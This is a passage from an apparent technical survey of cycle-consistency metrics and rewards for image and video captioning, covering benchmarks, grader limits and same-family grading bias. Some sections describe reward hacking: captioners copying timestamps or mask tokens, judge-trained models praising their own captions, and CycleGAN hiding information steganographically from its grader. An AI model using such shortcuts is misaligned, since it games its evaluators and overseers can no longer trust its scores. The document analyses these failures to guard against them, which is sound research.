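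One of the regions is a stove. A positive question checks for a detail that should be in the description, here the position of the control panel. The description earns 1 point for placing the panel at the back, loses 1 for placing it anywhere else, and gets 0 for not mentioning it. Some answers that are right but too vague earn half a point. A negative question checks for something that should be absent. The stove has coil burners, so the description loses a point for mentioning an induction cooktop and earns one for leaving it out. A description that fails to identify the stove can't earn points on either type of question, because otherwise a random text would do well on the negative ones.

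The final score is the average of the positive and negative percentages, which favors descriptions with little detail. "A white electric stove" could score close to 0 on the positive questions and 100 on the negative ones, averaging about 50. Several models that Lian and colleagues tested scored lower, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 41.2. The positive score is therefore more informative for detailed descriptions.

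Zhang and colleagues report their results with Llama 3.1 8B and also with GPT-4o, which could see the image:

| Grader | Model | Positive | Negative | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, text only | SAMTok | 43.5 | 80.4 | 61.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, text only | SAMTok after CycleGRPO | 51.2 | 84.2 | 67.7 |
| GPT-4o with the image | SAMTok | 59.0 | 81.0 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4o with the image | SAMTok after CycleGRPO | 63.9 | 84.4 | 74.1 |

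Changing the grader raised the average by 8.1 points for the untrained model and 6.4 for the trained one. The gain from training fell by only 1.7 points, from 5.8 to 4.1. The choice of grader therefore affects each model's score much more than the difference between the two models. Almost all of the shift is in the positive questions, perhaps because a stronger grader that can see the image accepts details in looser wording. The comparison can't confirm this explanation, because it changed the grader and gave it the image at the same time.

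Neither grader is a Qwen model, so the improvement isn't just the trained model scoring its own descriptions highly. But both graders used the same benchmark, so any gap in its questions affects both results. The gains were smaller for ordinary Qwen models that describe regions with box coordinates instead of mask tokens, ranging from 2.9 points for Qwen2.5-VL-3B to 4.0 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

A further experiment compared the loop with a direct judge. Zhang and colleagues trained one copy of SAMTok with rewards from Qwen2.5-72B, which compared each description with a reference caption. They trained another copy with CycleGRPO on the same images but without the captions. The CycleGRPO copy averaged 68.0 on DLC-Bench and the judge-trained copy 66.2. The difference came from the positive questions, where the CycleGRPO copy scored 50.6 and the judge-trained copy 46.7. On the negative questions, the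 judge-trained copy was slightly ahead, at 85.6 against 85.4.

The results were less favorable on questions about position. In GAR-Bench-VQA, the model looks at an image and answers multiple-choice questions about marked regions. CycleGRPO raised accuracy on color from 58.0% to 62.3%, but accuracy on position fell from 76.6% to 73.4%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the reward, because finding a mask again depends more on attributes such as color and shape than on spatial relations. This is plausible, since adding the location of a pair of glasses to a description doesn't increase the reward when the photograph contains only one pair.

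The evidence for the loss is weak, though. All the position scores in the comparison are multiples of 1/64, which suggests that the test had 64 position questions and the trained model got two fewer right. Accuracy on relations between objects fell by one point in the same test. When the team retrained the image version for its October paper, position accuracy was again 73.4%, but accuracy on relations rose by one point.

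### From regions to moments in a video

In October 2026, *Generalized CycleGRPO for Fine-Grained Multimodal Understanding and Grounding* extended the method to video. The region can now be a time interval, compared using temporal IoU, which measures overlap in seconds instead of pixels. In one test clip, the event lasted from 8 to 10.9 seconds. An earlier model, Open-o3-Video, marked 5 to 12 seconds, for an IoU of 2.9/7, or 0.41. The newly trained model marked 8 to 10 seconds, for an IoU of 2/2.9, or 0.69.

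Vague descriptions are a bigger problem in video, because the same thing often happens several times. "A man opens a door" may be true of three different moments, and a model searching the whole video cannot tell which one is meant. The reward therefore favors descriptions that mention what distinguishes the moment, such as what happened just before it.

It also makes cheating easy, because the captioning prompt includes the interval's start and end times and the model could copy them into its description. The localizer would then find the interval perfectly, even if the description contained no information about the event. To prevent this, the researchers penalize descriptions that contain timestamps and delete any timestamps before localization. They acknowledge that such rules can't cover every shortcut.

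When an event has a location in the frame as well as a time, its region is a series of timed boxes. A predicted box can count toward the overlap only if its time is within three seconds of the matching original box's time, and each original box can have only one match. A box around the right object at the wrong moment therefore scores zero, and extra boxes lower the score because they add to the union.

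The extension also dropped the factor Cᵢ from the localization reward. Each localization attempt is now compared only with other attempts from the same description. Cᵢ would multiply every reward in such a group by the same number, which cancels when the training formula divides by the standard deviation.

Training raised Qwen3-VL-4B's average temporal IoU on Charades, a dataset of household activities, from 45.6% to 51.9%, but barely changed it on QVHighlights, where it went from 61.7% to 61.8%. The model's descriptions also improved. Its main score on DOVE, a benchmark for captions of repeated events, rose from 14.8% to 33.3%, although a model trained only to localize reached 29.4%. According to the paper, the loop needs a model that can already do both jobs reasonably well, because a poor localizer gives the captioner a noisy reward.

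### Answering questions from the description alone

In the question loop, the comparator only checks answers against a key, so most of the difficulty is in choosing the questions and the reader. The reader is the text-only model that answers the questions from the description.

*CaptionQA* used GPT-5, GPT-4o and o4-mini to write questions for 69 categories of information that human experts had approved. Qwen2.5 72B then tried each question ten times without the image or a caption, and the team discarded those it answered correctly more often than chance. Checks by other models and by people raised the share of sound questions from 86–88% to 95–100%, depending on the type of image.

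The team also tested four candidates for the reader. A reader given no caption should choose "Cannot answer from the caption", an option the benchmark adds to every question except the yes-or-no ones. Qwen2.5 72B did so up to 92.61% of the time, so it still picked an answer in at least 7% of cases. GPT-5 was slightly better but roughly a hundred times slower, so the team chose Qwen2.5 72B. Its accuracy varied by only 0.02 points between runs.

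In the question loop, the same questions can also be answered from the image itself, which gives the caption score a natural ceiling that a redraw score lacks. On *CaptionQA*, the strongest proprietary models lost between 9.2 and 16.4 points when the answers had to come from their captions instead of the image, and open models lost between 11 and 32.4. Some of the loss may come from the reader rather than the captions.

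Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CapRL*, turned the question loop into a training reward. The reward for a caption c is the share of N sampled questions that the reader answers correctly:

R(c) = (1/N) · Σ 1[the answer to question k from c is correct]

The captioner was Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and the reader was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a much larger model from the same family, wrote five questions for each image. Qwen2.5-VL-3B then filtered the questions, keeping those it could usually answer with the image but not without it. This left about 75,000 images with questions.

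The subject model, the reader, the question writer and the filter all came from one family here, and the filter was the captioner before training. The filter therefore probably removed questions about any detail this small model couldn't see in the picture, so the reward could do little to teach the captioner to notice it.

Language models often favor options in a particular position, such as the first, so Xing and colleagues shuffled the options every time they asked a question. Repeated sampling helped cancel the remaining preference. The trained model averaged 47.3 on five benchmarks with one sampled question per caption, 48.4 with four, and 48.3 with eight.

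The number of questions per image made surprisingly little difference. Training with one question per image gave an average of 48.0 and training with three gave 48.5, compared with 40.6 for the untrained model. This is probably because the captioner isn't given the question, so it has to cover whatever someone might ask, and the questions across 20,000 images add up to a broad test. Scoring a single caption takes more questions, because one question tests very little of the text. *CaptionQA* therefore needs about fifty per image.

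Xing and colleagues also trained the same captioner with two direct judges, and both experiments went wrong. UnifiedReward, a model trained to predict preferences, had been trained on many short captions and gave higher scores to short ones. The captioner's output shrank to little more than the word "description". Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave higher scores to long captions, and the captioner learned to write long passages praising its own caption. On 11 benchmarks, the untrained captioner averaged 39.9, and the two judge-trained versions averaged 38.4 and 42.5. CapRL averaged 48.3, the same as Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

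That last comparison favors CapRL, because the test also had a model answer questions from the captions, and that model was a fine-tuned version of the one used in training. Better evidence comes from using the captions to train other models. InternLM2.5-7B, a language model from outside the Qwen family, averaged 59.6 on 12 benchmarks after training on a million CapRL captions and 57.4 after training on a million from DenseFusion, an older dataset. The two datasets contained different images, but Xing and colleagues also used CapRL to write new captions for the DenseFusion images. A Qwen model trained on the new captions averaged 59.9, compared with 57.1 for the original captions.

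### When guessing pays

The points for a wrong answer and for a missing one decide how cautious a captioner should be. Suppose a subject model is unsure whether the glasses have black frames and believes it with probability p. It can mention the color or leave it out. For a question with four options, the expected results are as follows, if the reader trusts the description and guesses only when it has to:

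| Scoring rule | Right detail | Wrong detail | No detail | Mentioning it pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CapRL | 1 | 0 | about 0.25 | 0.25 |
| *CaptionQA* | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| DLC-Bench, positive question | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.50 |

The 0.30 comes from a rule that gives "Cannot answer" slightly more credit than a random guess earns on average. Even so, under both CapRL and *CaptionQA* a captioner can raise its score by stating details that are more likely wrong than right. DLC-Bench is stricter because it deducts points.

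Later results fit this pattern. In *CapRL++*, Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested the trained image captioner on HAT, a benchmark that scores coverage and factuality separately. Coverage rose from 59.3 to 73.7, passing the 69.7 of Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Factuality rose only from 79.3 to 80.5, below the larger model's 83.8. The scoring rule may be only part of the reason factuality improved so little, since a longer list of details also gives a small model more chances to be wrong.

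Yang and colleagues added a reward for brevity to discourage padding. The reward is 1 for captions of up to 2,048 tokens, then falls steadily to 0 at 3,072. This limit stops only extreme cases, since 2,048 tokens is well over a thousand words. They also used two models to write the questions, Qwen3-VL-235B and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, so that the questions wouldn't reflect just one model's biases.

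Their method also covers video, and it treats timestamps in the opposite way to Generalized CycleGRPO, giving a caption a small extra reward if its timestamps are valid and in chronological order. Both rules suit their tasks. The reconstruction model in Generalized CycleGRPO has to find an interval, so a timestamp would give away the answer. Here, a reader has to answer questions such as when a man first opens a blue door, so the caption should include the time.

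### What each loop can detect

A few descriptions of the glasses show how the loops differ. Suppose there is one pair beside the open book, with black frames and undamaged lenses.

| Description | Region loop | Question loop |
|---|---|---|
| "Glasses" | High, because there is only one pair | Low if there are questions about color or position |
| "An object on the table" | Low | Low |
| "Red-framed glasses beside the book" | Probably high | Loses the question about color, if there is one |
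| "Black-framed glasses with a cracked lens" | Probably high | Loses nothing unless a question covers the lenses |

If there were a second black pair on the chair, "black-framed glasses" would lead the reconstruction model to the wrong pair about half the time. The region loop would detect this ambiguity even if nobody had planned for it, while a question loop would detect it only if someone had thought to ask where the glasses were.

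Wrong details are harder for the region loop to catch, since the reconstruction model can ignore them and still find the right object. Zhang and colleagues try to prevent this by including the instruction "Ensure that all details mentioned about the object are accurate" in their localization prompt. The model should return no mask if nothing in the image fits. How well this works depends on how readily the model rejects a description. For expressions in a standard test that referred to nothing in the image, SAMTok correctly returned no mask only 58.7% of the time before CycleGRPO training and 92.1% of the time after it.

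Zhang and colleagues credit the loop for this improvement, but the training data also included 1,000 expressions without a target, taken from the same dataset as the test. A version trained without the full loop reached 97.9%, so these examples are a more likely cause than the loop. Rejecting an expression that matches nothing in the image is also easier than rejecting a description that gives one wrong color for glasses that are there.

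Still, the region loop seems to discourage some false content. CycleGRPO raised the negative score on DLC-Bench by almost 4 points with Llama 3.1 8B as the grader, and in the comparison with the direct judge it did about as well as a reward based on reference captions. The negative questions cover objects outside the region and parts that aren't visible. Mistakes about these are likely to make the reconstruction model pick the wrong region, more so than a mistake like giving the wrong color for the only pair of glasses in an image.

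The question loop can catch such an error directly, but only if one of its questions covers it. DLC-Bench has about nine questions per region. Lian and colleagues print a sample description that gives the stove "a smooth, flat cooktop", which is hard to reconcile with coil burners. The description earned full points on both questions they show, because one was about the control panel and the other only checked for the word "induction" or an equivalent.

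## What a high score fails to show even with an independent grader

A grader from an unrelated model family can still give a poor description a high score, or a good description a low one. Some causes lie in the loop itself, and an evaluator should check for them before looking for bias. Otherwise, the evaluator may blame family bias when two graders disagree about a subject model because one of them can't count.

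### Details that the grader fills in

Image generators tend to fill in missing details with something typical. Suppose a description of the tabby photograph mentions a soccer ball but not its colors. The generator will probably draw a black-and-white ball, like the one in the photograph, in which case the omission wouldn't lower the score. If the ball in the photograph were orange, the same omission would lower it.

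The expected cost of leaving out a detail is roughly

cost = (1 − p) · c

where p is the probability that the generator adds the right detail unprompted and c is the drop in the score when it adds a wrong one. Suppose c is 0.04 and the generator draws soccer balls in black and white 95% of the time. Leaving out the colors then costs 0.002 for an ordinary ball and almost 0.04 for an orange one. If single drawings vary as much as in the earlier five-seed example, it would take about 1,900 drawings from each description to bring the standard error of the difference down to 0.001. In practice, nobody would notice the omission.

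The question loop has a similar weakness. A question about the ball's colors could pass *CaptionQA*'s filter for guessable questions, because a model without a caption doesn't know what kind of ball it is. Once the description mentions a soccer ball, the reader can guess the colors. The region loop has the same problem when a photograph contains one large object, because the reconstruction model may mark that object after reading almost any description.

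To detect gap filling, an evaluator can delete one detail at a time and score the description again. If the score doesn't change, the score is not evidence that the subject model noticed that detail. Photographs with unusual details, like the orange ball, make a harder test. Whether the omission is a fault is debatable, because a person who reads "soccer ball" will also imagine a black-and-white one. The omission matters mainly when someone uses the score to measure how complete the description is.

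### Correct descriptions that score badly

The subject model's correct description can also score low if the grader can't draw or find what it describes. A generator may draw four candles instead of five, misspell a shop sign or put a cup on the wrong side of a plate. Dahal and colleagues note that such generator failures affect cycle scores. In one of their examples, people gave 3 out of 4 to a caption about a young girl in a purple shirt and a pink headband, but it scored 0.182 on the redraw part of their metric, on a scale from 0 to 1. They think the comparator lowered the score for small visual differences that people don't mind.

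Object detectors can also add errors. Cui and colleagues point out that current detectors are trained mostly on COCO, which covers a limited number of categories. CAMScore could therefore miss an unusual object even when the caption and the drawing both include it.

In the region loop, the reconstruction model can misread a correct description. Zhang and colleagues show a test expression for a lady in black on the left and "a black phone held by the old guy" on the right. SAMTok, their model before CycleGRPO training, also marked the man's coat. A subject model that had written that expression would have lost points for SAMTok's mistake.

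Such mistakes can be very common. Zhang and colleagues also tested SAMTok on 804 samples from GroundingME, a benchmark of scenes with several objects that differ only slightly. Even with the benchmark's own reference descriptions, SAMTok reached an average IoU of only 29.5%. A subject model that wrote the same descriptions would have received the same low score.

One warning sign is that every subject model scores badly on the same images, especially those with lettering or many similar objects. Another is that adding a true detail to a description lowers its score. The most direct check is to have the grader score descriptions that people have verified. Their average score is a practical ceiling for that grader on those images, and it may be far below 100.

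Dahal and colleagues include something close to this check in their metric. Stable Diffusion 3 draws one picture from the subject model's caption and another from a human reference caption. The metric averages the first picture's similarity to the original photograph and its similarity to the second picture. The two separate values would be more useful than their average for finding the fault. If the first picture is unlike the photograph but very like the second picture, the generator is probably responsible, unless both captions leave out the same thing.

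### One score for two models' skills

After CycleGRPO training, the average IoU on GroundingME rose from 29.5% to 37.3%. The descriptions were the same in both tests, so the whole gain came from better localization. A simple model of the region loop shows how the two skills combine. Let a be the share of descriptions that single out the right object, and b the share of those from which the reconstruction model finds it. If it always fails on the other descriptions, the success rate is

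success = a · b

A success rate of 0.60 could come from a = 0.75 and b = 0.80, or from a = 0.60 and a perfect reconstruction model (b = 1). Zhang and colleagues write that a low caption reward indicates that the description is either hallucinated or too vague. This is safe to conclude only if b is close to 1, and on GroundingME b was far below 1.

Verified descriptions have an a close to 1, so their success rate estimates b. If that rate is 0.80, a subject model with a success rate of 0.60 has an a of about 0.75. This correction assumes that the reconstruction model handles every subject model's style equally well. If it works better on short phrases than on long paragraphs, b will differ between subject models and the ranking may change. An evaluator can check this by asking people to find the region in a sample of the failed cases. Where people succeed, the reconstruction model caused the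 failure.

### Answers hidden in the description

A description can also give the answer in a form that is useless to a human reader. The video version of CycleGRPO has to remove timestamps for this reason. The image version allows a similar shortcut because its captioning prompt contains the mask tokens that the localizer has to produce. A caption that copied those tokens would earn a full reward without describing anything.

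Copied coordinates are easy to spot and delete. If recovery is nearly perfect with them and poor without them, the rest of the description contributed little to the recovery. A code that nobody recognizes is harder to deal with, and work on images provides a well-known example.

In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, F, turned a photograph into a map, and another, G, turned the map back into a photograph. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The roof was plain gray on the map, yet the reconstructed photograph had the dots in exactly the same places.

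The map still contained the dots, but as a pattern too faint to see. Many different photographs can correspond to a single map, since a map doesn't show the color of a roof or the position of every tree. Training nevertheless rewarded the networks for recovering the exact photograph, so they learned to store the missing information invisibly. Chu and colleagues tested this by adding random noise z to the map and measuring how much the recovered photograph changed:

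V = E ‖G(F(x) + z) − G(F(x))‖₁

V nearly reached its maximum once the noise had a standard deviation of 3/256, or three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file, which is too small a change for people to see. Compressing the map as a JPEG also destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise had much less effect, which suggests that most of the information was in very fine patterns rather than the visible shapes on the map.

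CycleGAN trains both networks together, but freezing the grader doesn't fully remove the risk. Chu and colleagues searched for small changes to a map that would make the finished G produce a photograph of their choice, and found them for almost any starting map. The changes needed became smaller as CycleGAN's training went on, so training had also made G easier to exploit. By analogy, the risk is probably greater in CycleGRPO, which trains both roles, than in CycleCap, which doesn't. It should be very low for a subject model that never trained on the score.

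Paraphrasing a description is the equivalent of adding noise to a map. An evaluator can have another model reword the text without changing its meaning, then score it again. A large drop suggests that the score depended on particular words or their order. Paraphrasing can also lose real details, so the evaluator should reword some human-written descriptions too and compare the drops. Hidden codes are unlikely to explain most of CycleGRPO's improvement, because unrelated graders also gave its descriptions higher scores.

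### Finding something without describing it fully

As the glasses example showed, a single word can be enough to find an object. *Generalized CycleGRPO for Fine-Grained Multimodal Understanding and Grounding* acknowledges that successful recovery doesn't guarantee that a caption is complete or free of unsupported details.

The paper's DOVE benchmark gives some idea of how much a description can leave out. It has 1,223 questions about events that occur more than once in a video, covering the order of actions, changes in people or objects, and outcomes. A text-only judge decides whether a description supports the right answer, supports a wrong one or doesn't contain enough information. The paper reports the first and last of these, and subtraction gives the share of wrong answers:

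| Qwen3-VL-4B | Right answer | Wrong answer | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.7% | 10.2% | 75.1% |
| After training | 33.4% | 15.9% | 50.7% |

Training on recovery clearly made the descriptions more informative. They still left out the answers to half of the questions, and only 14.6% of the events had every question answered correctly. Wrong answers also became more common because the descriptions addressed more questions, although the share of addressed questions answered wrongly fell from about 41% to 32%. The recovery score combines all of this into one number.

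An evaluator can detect this fault by measuring coverage and truth separately, as DOVE does. Another test is to insert a false detail that doesn't affect which object the description fits, like the red frames in the earlier example. If the score stays the same, the loop isn't checking that kind of detail.

### How often direct judges miss an error

One possible remedy is to show both the image and the description to a direct judge, which could notice that the frames are black. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, April 2026) tested how well such judges notice errors. The test started with 600 questions about images and 750 prompts for image generators. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the correct answers and then produced versions with deliberate errors, such as turning a dalmatian into a labrador, moving a book from under a table to the top of it, adding a statue to a park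 or changing 15% to 12%.

For the image generation prompts, Gemini 3 Pro Image drew a correct picture and then edited it according to Gemini 3.1 Pro's instructions. The edits included changing a red car to blue, pointing shadows toward the light and misspelling "COFFEE" on a shop sign. The benchmark has more than 4,000 altered answers and pictures, covering 40 kinds of change. People reviewed all of them, rejected errors that were too obvious and put harmless changes, such as paraphrases, in a separate group.

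The judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B. The ranges below cover all four judges and, for single scores and pairwise comparison, four different prompts:

| Method | What counts as a miss | Errors in text | Errors in pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | The score doesn't change | 24.6–47.6% | 32.1–56.3% |
| Comparison with a correct reference | The altered version gets a perfect score | 15.1–21.8% | 21.7–30.0% |
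| Pairwise comparison | The judge doesn't choose the original alone | 11.6–22.8% | 17.7–36.1% |

Khan and colleagues suggest that pairwise comparison did better because many of the errors are small mismatches in otherwise fluent text. A judge that sees both versions can compare them, while one that sees a single version has to find the error unaided and then decide how many points to deduct. The judge's written explanation sometimes mentioned a mistake that the score didn't reflect, and this happened more often with single scores than in pairwise comparison. Asking for separate verdicts on several aspects of quality usually helped, but giving the judge more room to reason did not help consistently.

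The three methods define a miss differently, so their percentages aren't strictly comparable. With the simplest prompt, between 32.3% and 44.1% of the single scores for text stayed the same after a real error, and between 43.1% and 50.0% stayed the same after a harmless change. Many of the score changes counted as detections may therefore have had nothing to do with the error.

Pairwise judges had a related problem: they usually preferred one version of a text when both were equally good. A harmless change left their verdict unaffected in only 12.0% to 22.5% of cases. This habit alone doesn't explain their success with real errors, since picking at random would miss about half of them. But the two versions in this test differed only in the inserted change, while descriptions from two subject models differ in almost every sentence, so pairwise judges would probably miss more errors there.

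A further experiment partly supports this. When Khan and colleagues replaced the reference answers with newly generated correct ones, Gemini's miss rate rose from 15.1% to 18.8% for text but fell from 21.7% to 16.5% for pictures, so extra differences don't always make the task harder. Gemini had the lowest miss rates in most of the pairwise tests, but it also wrote the original answers and the errors, so its lead is hard to interpret.

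These miss rates don't apply directly to the redraw or region loops, because the judges didn't have to reconstruct anything. They are more relevant to loops in which a vision-language model compares the pictures or answers questions about them. They also mean that an evaluator who uses a direct judge to check a cycle score should expect the judge to miss many errors.

### The case for cycle scores

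CAMScore agrees well with people on average, but the agreement varies widely with the kind of captions compared. It correlates with expert ratings, and on Pascal-50S, a set of 4,000 caption pairs, Cui and colleagues report that it chose the caption people preferred 85.8% of the time. It did so 99.6% of the time when one human caption was correct and the other incorrect, 77.4% when machines wrote both captions, and 68.8% when people wrote both and both were correct. A comparison of two subject models is most like the case with two machine captions, though the captions of two good models may be closer to the case with two correct human captions.

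In Dahal and colleagues' tests on Flickr8k, the redraw component alone had a Kendall correlation of 48.8 with human ratings, compared with 58.4 for the full metric, which also uses two measures without redrawing. When they replaced the redraw component with BERTScore, which only compares the caption with a reference text, and refitted the weights, the combined metric still reached 57.8. Redrawing therefore added little on these short captions.

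Another argument is that recovery is a harder test than plausibility, because a vague description can sound reasonable to a judge and still lead to the wrong moment in a video. *Generalized CycleGRPO* tested this by training the same model with different rewards. A reward based on comparison with reference captions raised the model's main DOVE score from 14.8% to 17.0%, while a reward for successful recovery raised it to 30.1%. This is good evidence that rewarding recovery discourages vague descriptions.

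Zhang and colleagues argue that recovery also tracks accuracy. In their sample descriptions from training, the accurate, detailed ones led back to the right region, and the inaccurate or vague ones did not. These are selected examples without a measured correlation, and they don't separate errors that mislead the localizer from errors that don't affect its result.

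## How a grader from the same family raises the score

A wrong word in a description lowers a cycle-consistency score only if it misleads the grader. If the subject model calls a goat an antelope and the grader marks the goat anyway, the score doesn't drop. Any grader may occasionally overlook an error this way, but one from the subject's own family may do so far more often. This can happen because the two models perceive images or use words similarly, or because the grader favors familiar text.

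Models with shared perception misread a picture in the same way. Suppose a photograph shows a goat and a deer, and the subject model describes the goat as "the antelope". A related reconstruction model also takes the goat for an antelope, so it marks the goat and the description gets a high score. An unrelated model that recognizes the goat has to guess which animal is meant, and it may well choose the deer.

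Shared word usage can raise the score even when both models read the picture correctly. Suppose a woman faces the camera with a cup on either side of her. The subject model has to describe one cup and writes "the cup on the left", meaning the woman's left. Most people would choose the cup on the left side of the picture, which is the wrong one. A grader from the same family that uses "left" in the same unusual way chooses the intended cup, so a description that would mislead most people gets full marks.

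A preference for familiar text can raise the score when the grader gives a rating. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the text with the highest probability tends to resemble the model's own writing. If more probable text gets higher ratings, the grader will favor descriptions written by itself or by models in its family, even if it reads the picture correctly and the descriptions use every word in its ordinary sense.

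### How much the score can rise

Let e be the share of a subject model's descriptions that are wrong. Let h be the chance that the grader recovers the original from a right description, and c the chance that it does so from a wrong one. The expected score is

score = (1 − e) · h + e · c

A good grader has a high h and a low c. If a related and an unrelated grader have the same h, they differ only in the last term, and the related grader inflates the score by

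inflation = e · (cᵣ − cᵤ)

where cᵣ is the value of c for the related grader and cᵤ the value for the unrelated one.

Suppose 20% of the descriptions are wrong, and both graders recover the original from 90% of the right ones. The related grader also recovers it from 80% of the wrong ones, while the unrelated grader does so from only 10%. The related grader's score is 0.8 · 0.9 + 0.2 · 0.8 = 0.88, and the unrelated grader's is 0.8 · 0.9 + 0.2 · 0.1 = 0.74, so the inflation is 0.14.

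A better subject model, with only 10% of its descriptions wrong, fares as follows:

| Subject model | Share wrong | Unrelated grader | Grading itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Better | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

The better model scores higher if the unrelated grader scores both. If the weaker model grades itself and the unrelated grader scores only the better model, the weaker model scores higher, 0.88 to 0.82. It could get 80% of its descriptions wrong before its self-graded score fell to 0.82.

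Letting every model grade itself keeps the order right in this example but almost removes the gap between scores. The gap between two subjects' scores is the difference in their error shares multiplied by (h − c), so it shrinks as c approaches h. Here it falls from 0.08 to 0.01, and ordinary noise could easily reverse the order.

The value of c is an average over all kinds of mistakes. A mistake like the wrong color for the only pair of glasses isn't penalized, but it doesn't inflate the score, because cᵣ and cᵤ are both high. Only mistakes that would mislead an unrelated grader can inflate the score.

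The numbers in the example are invented and describe a severe case. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) measured something close to c for text and code. They had twelve models judge whether answers met criteria that a program could also check, and counted how often each judge passed an answer that had failed. On a coding benchmark, GPT-5 made this mistake 20 times as often for its own answers as for those of unrelated models, and 12 times as often for those of its relative GPT-oss-120B.

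For 10 of the 12 judges, however, the ratio for their own answers was between 0.8 and 2.2, compared with 8 in the invented example. If cᵤ is 0.1, a ratio of 2.2 raises c to 0.22, and with e = 0.2 the inflation is about 0.02. The ratio alone doesn't determine the inflation, because a ratio of 20 could mean a rise from 0.01 to 0.20 or from 0.04 to 0.80.

The value of 0.1 for an unrelated grader may also be too low. Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, gave about 17,000 questions about images to three small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They counted a model as failing a question only if it got the question wrong three times. In each pair of models, both failed between 32% and 37% of the questions that at least one of them failed. If two models fail equally many questions, each fails about half of the questions the other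 fails.

When both models in a pair were wrong, they made the same type of mistake, such as miscounting, in 71% to 76% of cases. That figure probably overstates their similarity, because the question often determines the type of mistake, and two models can both miscount without arriving at the same number.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* used a stricter test on text questions, with 349 models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with about 13% for random choices. Being from the same company added about 7 percentage points to this rate, and having the same architecture added about 8. An unrelated grader would therefore overlook many of the same mistakes as a related one, at least on questions like these.

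### What each loop leaves open

The comparator largely determines whether a preference for familiar text can affect the score. Intersection over union depends only on the two regions, so pleasant or familiar wording can't raise it directly, even in CycleGRPO, which uses self-grading. But the reconstruction model still has to read the description and the picture before it marks a region, so it could share the tested model's ways of perceiving images and using words.

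| Design | Shared perception | Shared usage | Preference for familiar text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region loop with intersection over union | Open | Open | Closed |
| Question loop with a text-only reader | Open if a relative wrote the answer key | Open | Closed |
| Redrawing with an image encoder as comparator | Open if the encoder makes the same confusions | Open | Closed |
| Direct judge | Open | Probably open | Open |

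In the question loop, the reader never sees the picture, so it can't misread it. The risk comes from the questions and the answer key. If a model from the same family as the subject model wrote the key and also mistook the goat for an antelope, the wrong description will lead the reader to the answer that the key marks correct. People can prevent this by checking the key against the picture.

Redrawing works differently because the comparator has the original picture. If a description calls a goat an "antelope", the image generator should draw an antelope, and the comparator should give it a low similarity score against the original. This fails if the comparator's encoder barely distinguishes the two animals. It also fails if the generator learned from captions that called goats antelopes, because it may draw a goat. A better comparator wouldn't fix this second failure, which is a case of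 shared usage.

A direct judge is the most exposed to shared biases because it reads the picture, interprets the description and then rates the text. It may accept "antelope" because it makes the same visual mistake as the tested model, accept "left" because it uses the word the same way, and add a few points because the sentence resembles its own writing. A reader can't tell from the final rating which of these happened.

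### Why related models resemble each other

A vision-language model usually has a connector that converts the vision encoder's output into a form the backbone can process. Training all three from scratch is expensive, so developers often reuse parts and data from earlier models.

The LLaVA models are a well-documented case. According to Koyama and colleagues, LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna-7B reused LLaVA-1.5's trained connector and data from its instruction tuning, the stage in which a model learns to follow requests. LLaVA-OneVision then learned partly from detailed captions written by LLaVA-NeXT-34B. If the older model calls some goats antelopes, the newer one learns the same mistake from its captions, and each will accept that mistake when grading the other.

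A model can also pick up mistakes from another company's model by training on captions that model wrote or edited. For instance, GPT-4o isn't a fully independent grader for RICO-Flash, which was trained on captions that GPT-4o had corrected.

It is harder to tell which shared part matters most. In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) searched a huge collection of web images for pictures in which a model reports an object that isn't there. PaliGemma, for example, reported a leopard in pictures of beads. They then showed the pictures that fooled one model to other models. The results below are for pictures that fooled LLaVA-NeXT Mistral, which uses CLIP as its vision encoder. The last column gives the share of pictures in which each model correctly reported an object that was there.

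| Model tested | Vision encoder | Backbone | Also fooled | Correctly said yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna | CLIP | Vicuna | 67% | 87% |
| LLaVA-NeXT Llama | CLIP | Llama 3.0 | 42% | 81% |
| Prismatic with CLIP | CLIP | Vicuna | 67% | 83% |
| Prismatic with SigLIP | SigLIP | Vicuna | 51% | 77% |
| PaliGemma | SigLIP | Gemma | 39% | 81% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | Custom | Qwen2 | 25% | 85% |
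| Llama 3.2-VL | Custom | Llama 3.1 | 14% | 80% |

The two other LLaVA-NeXT models shared far more of these mistakes than Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL did. This is consistent with family resemblance, but PaliGemma doesn't fit this explanation well. It has a different encoder and backbone, yet it shared almost as many mistakes as LLaVA-NeXT Llama, and the two were equally good at reporting objects that were there. Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL may simply be less prone to these mistakes.

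Of the two Prismatic models, which differ only in their encoder, the one with CLIP was fooled more often, probably because it is easier to fool in general rather than because it shares CLIP. Pictures that had fooled PaliGemma, which uses SigLIP, also fooled the CLIP version more often, by 60% to 44%. The backbone matters as well, since the three LLaVA-NeXT models have the same encoder and training procedure, but the pictures that fooled PaliGemma fooled them at rates from 26% for Llama to 49% for Vicuna.

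Two models with different encoders could still share many mistakes if their backbones or training data lead them to use visual evidence in the same way. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) used small probes to check whether a model's internal activations contained the evidence needed for the right answer. It estimates that this evidence was present but not used properly in 84.4% of a LLaVA model's errors and 70.0% of a Qwen model's, with conservative lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%.

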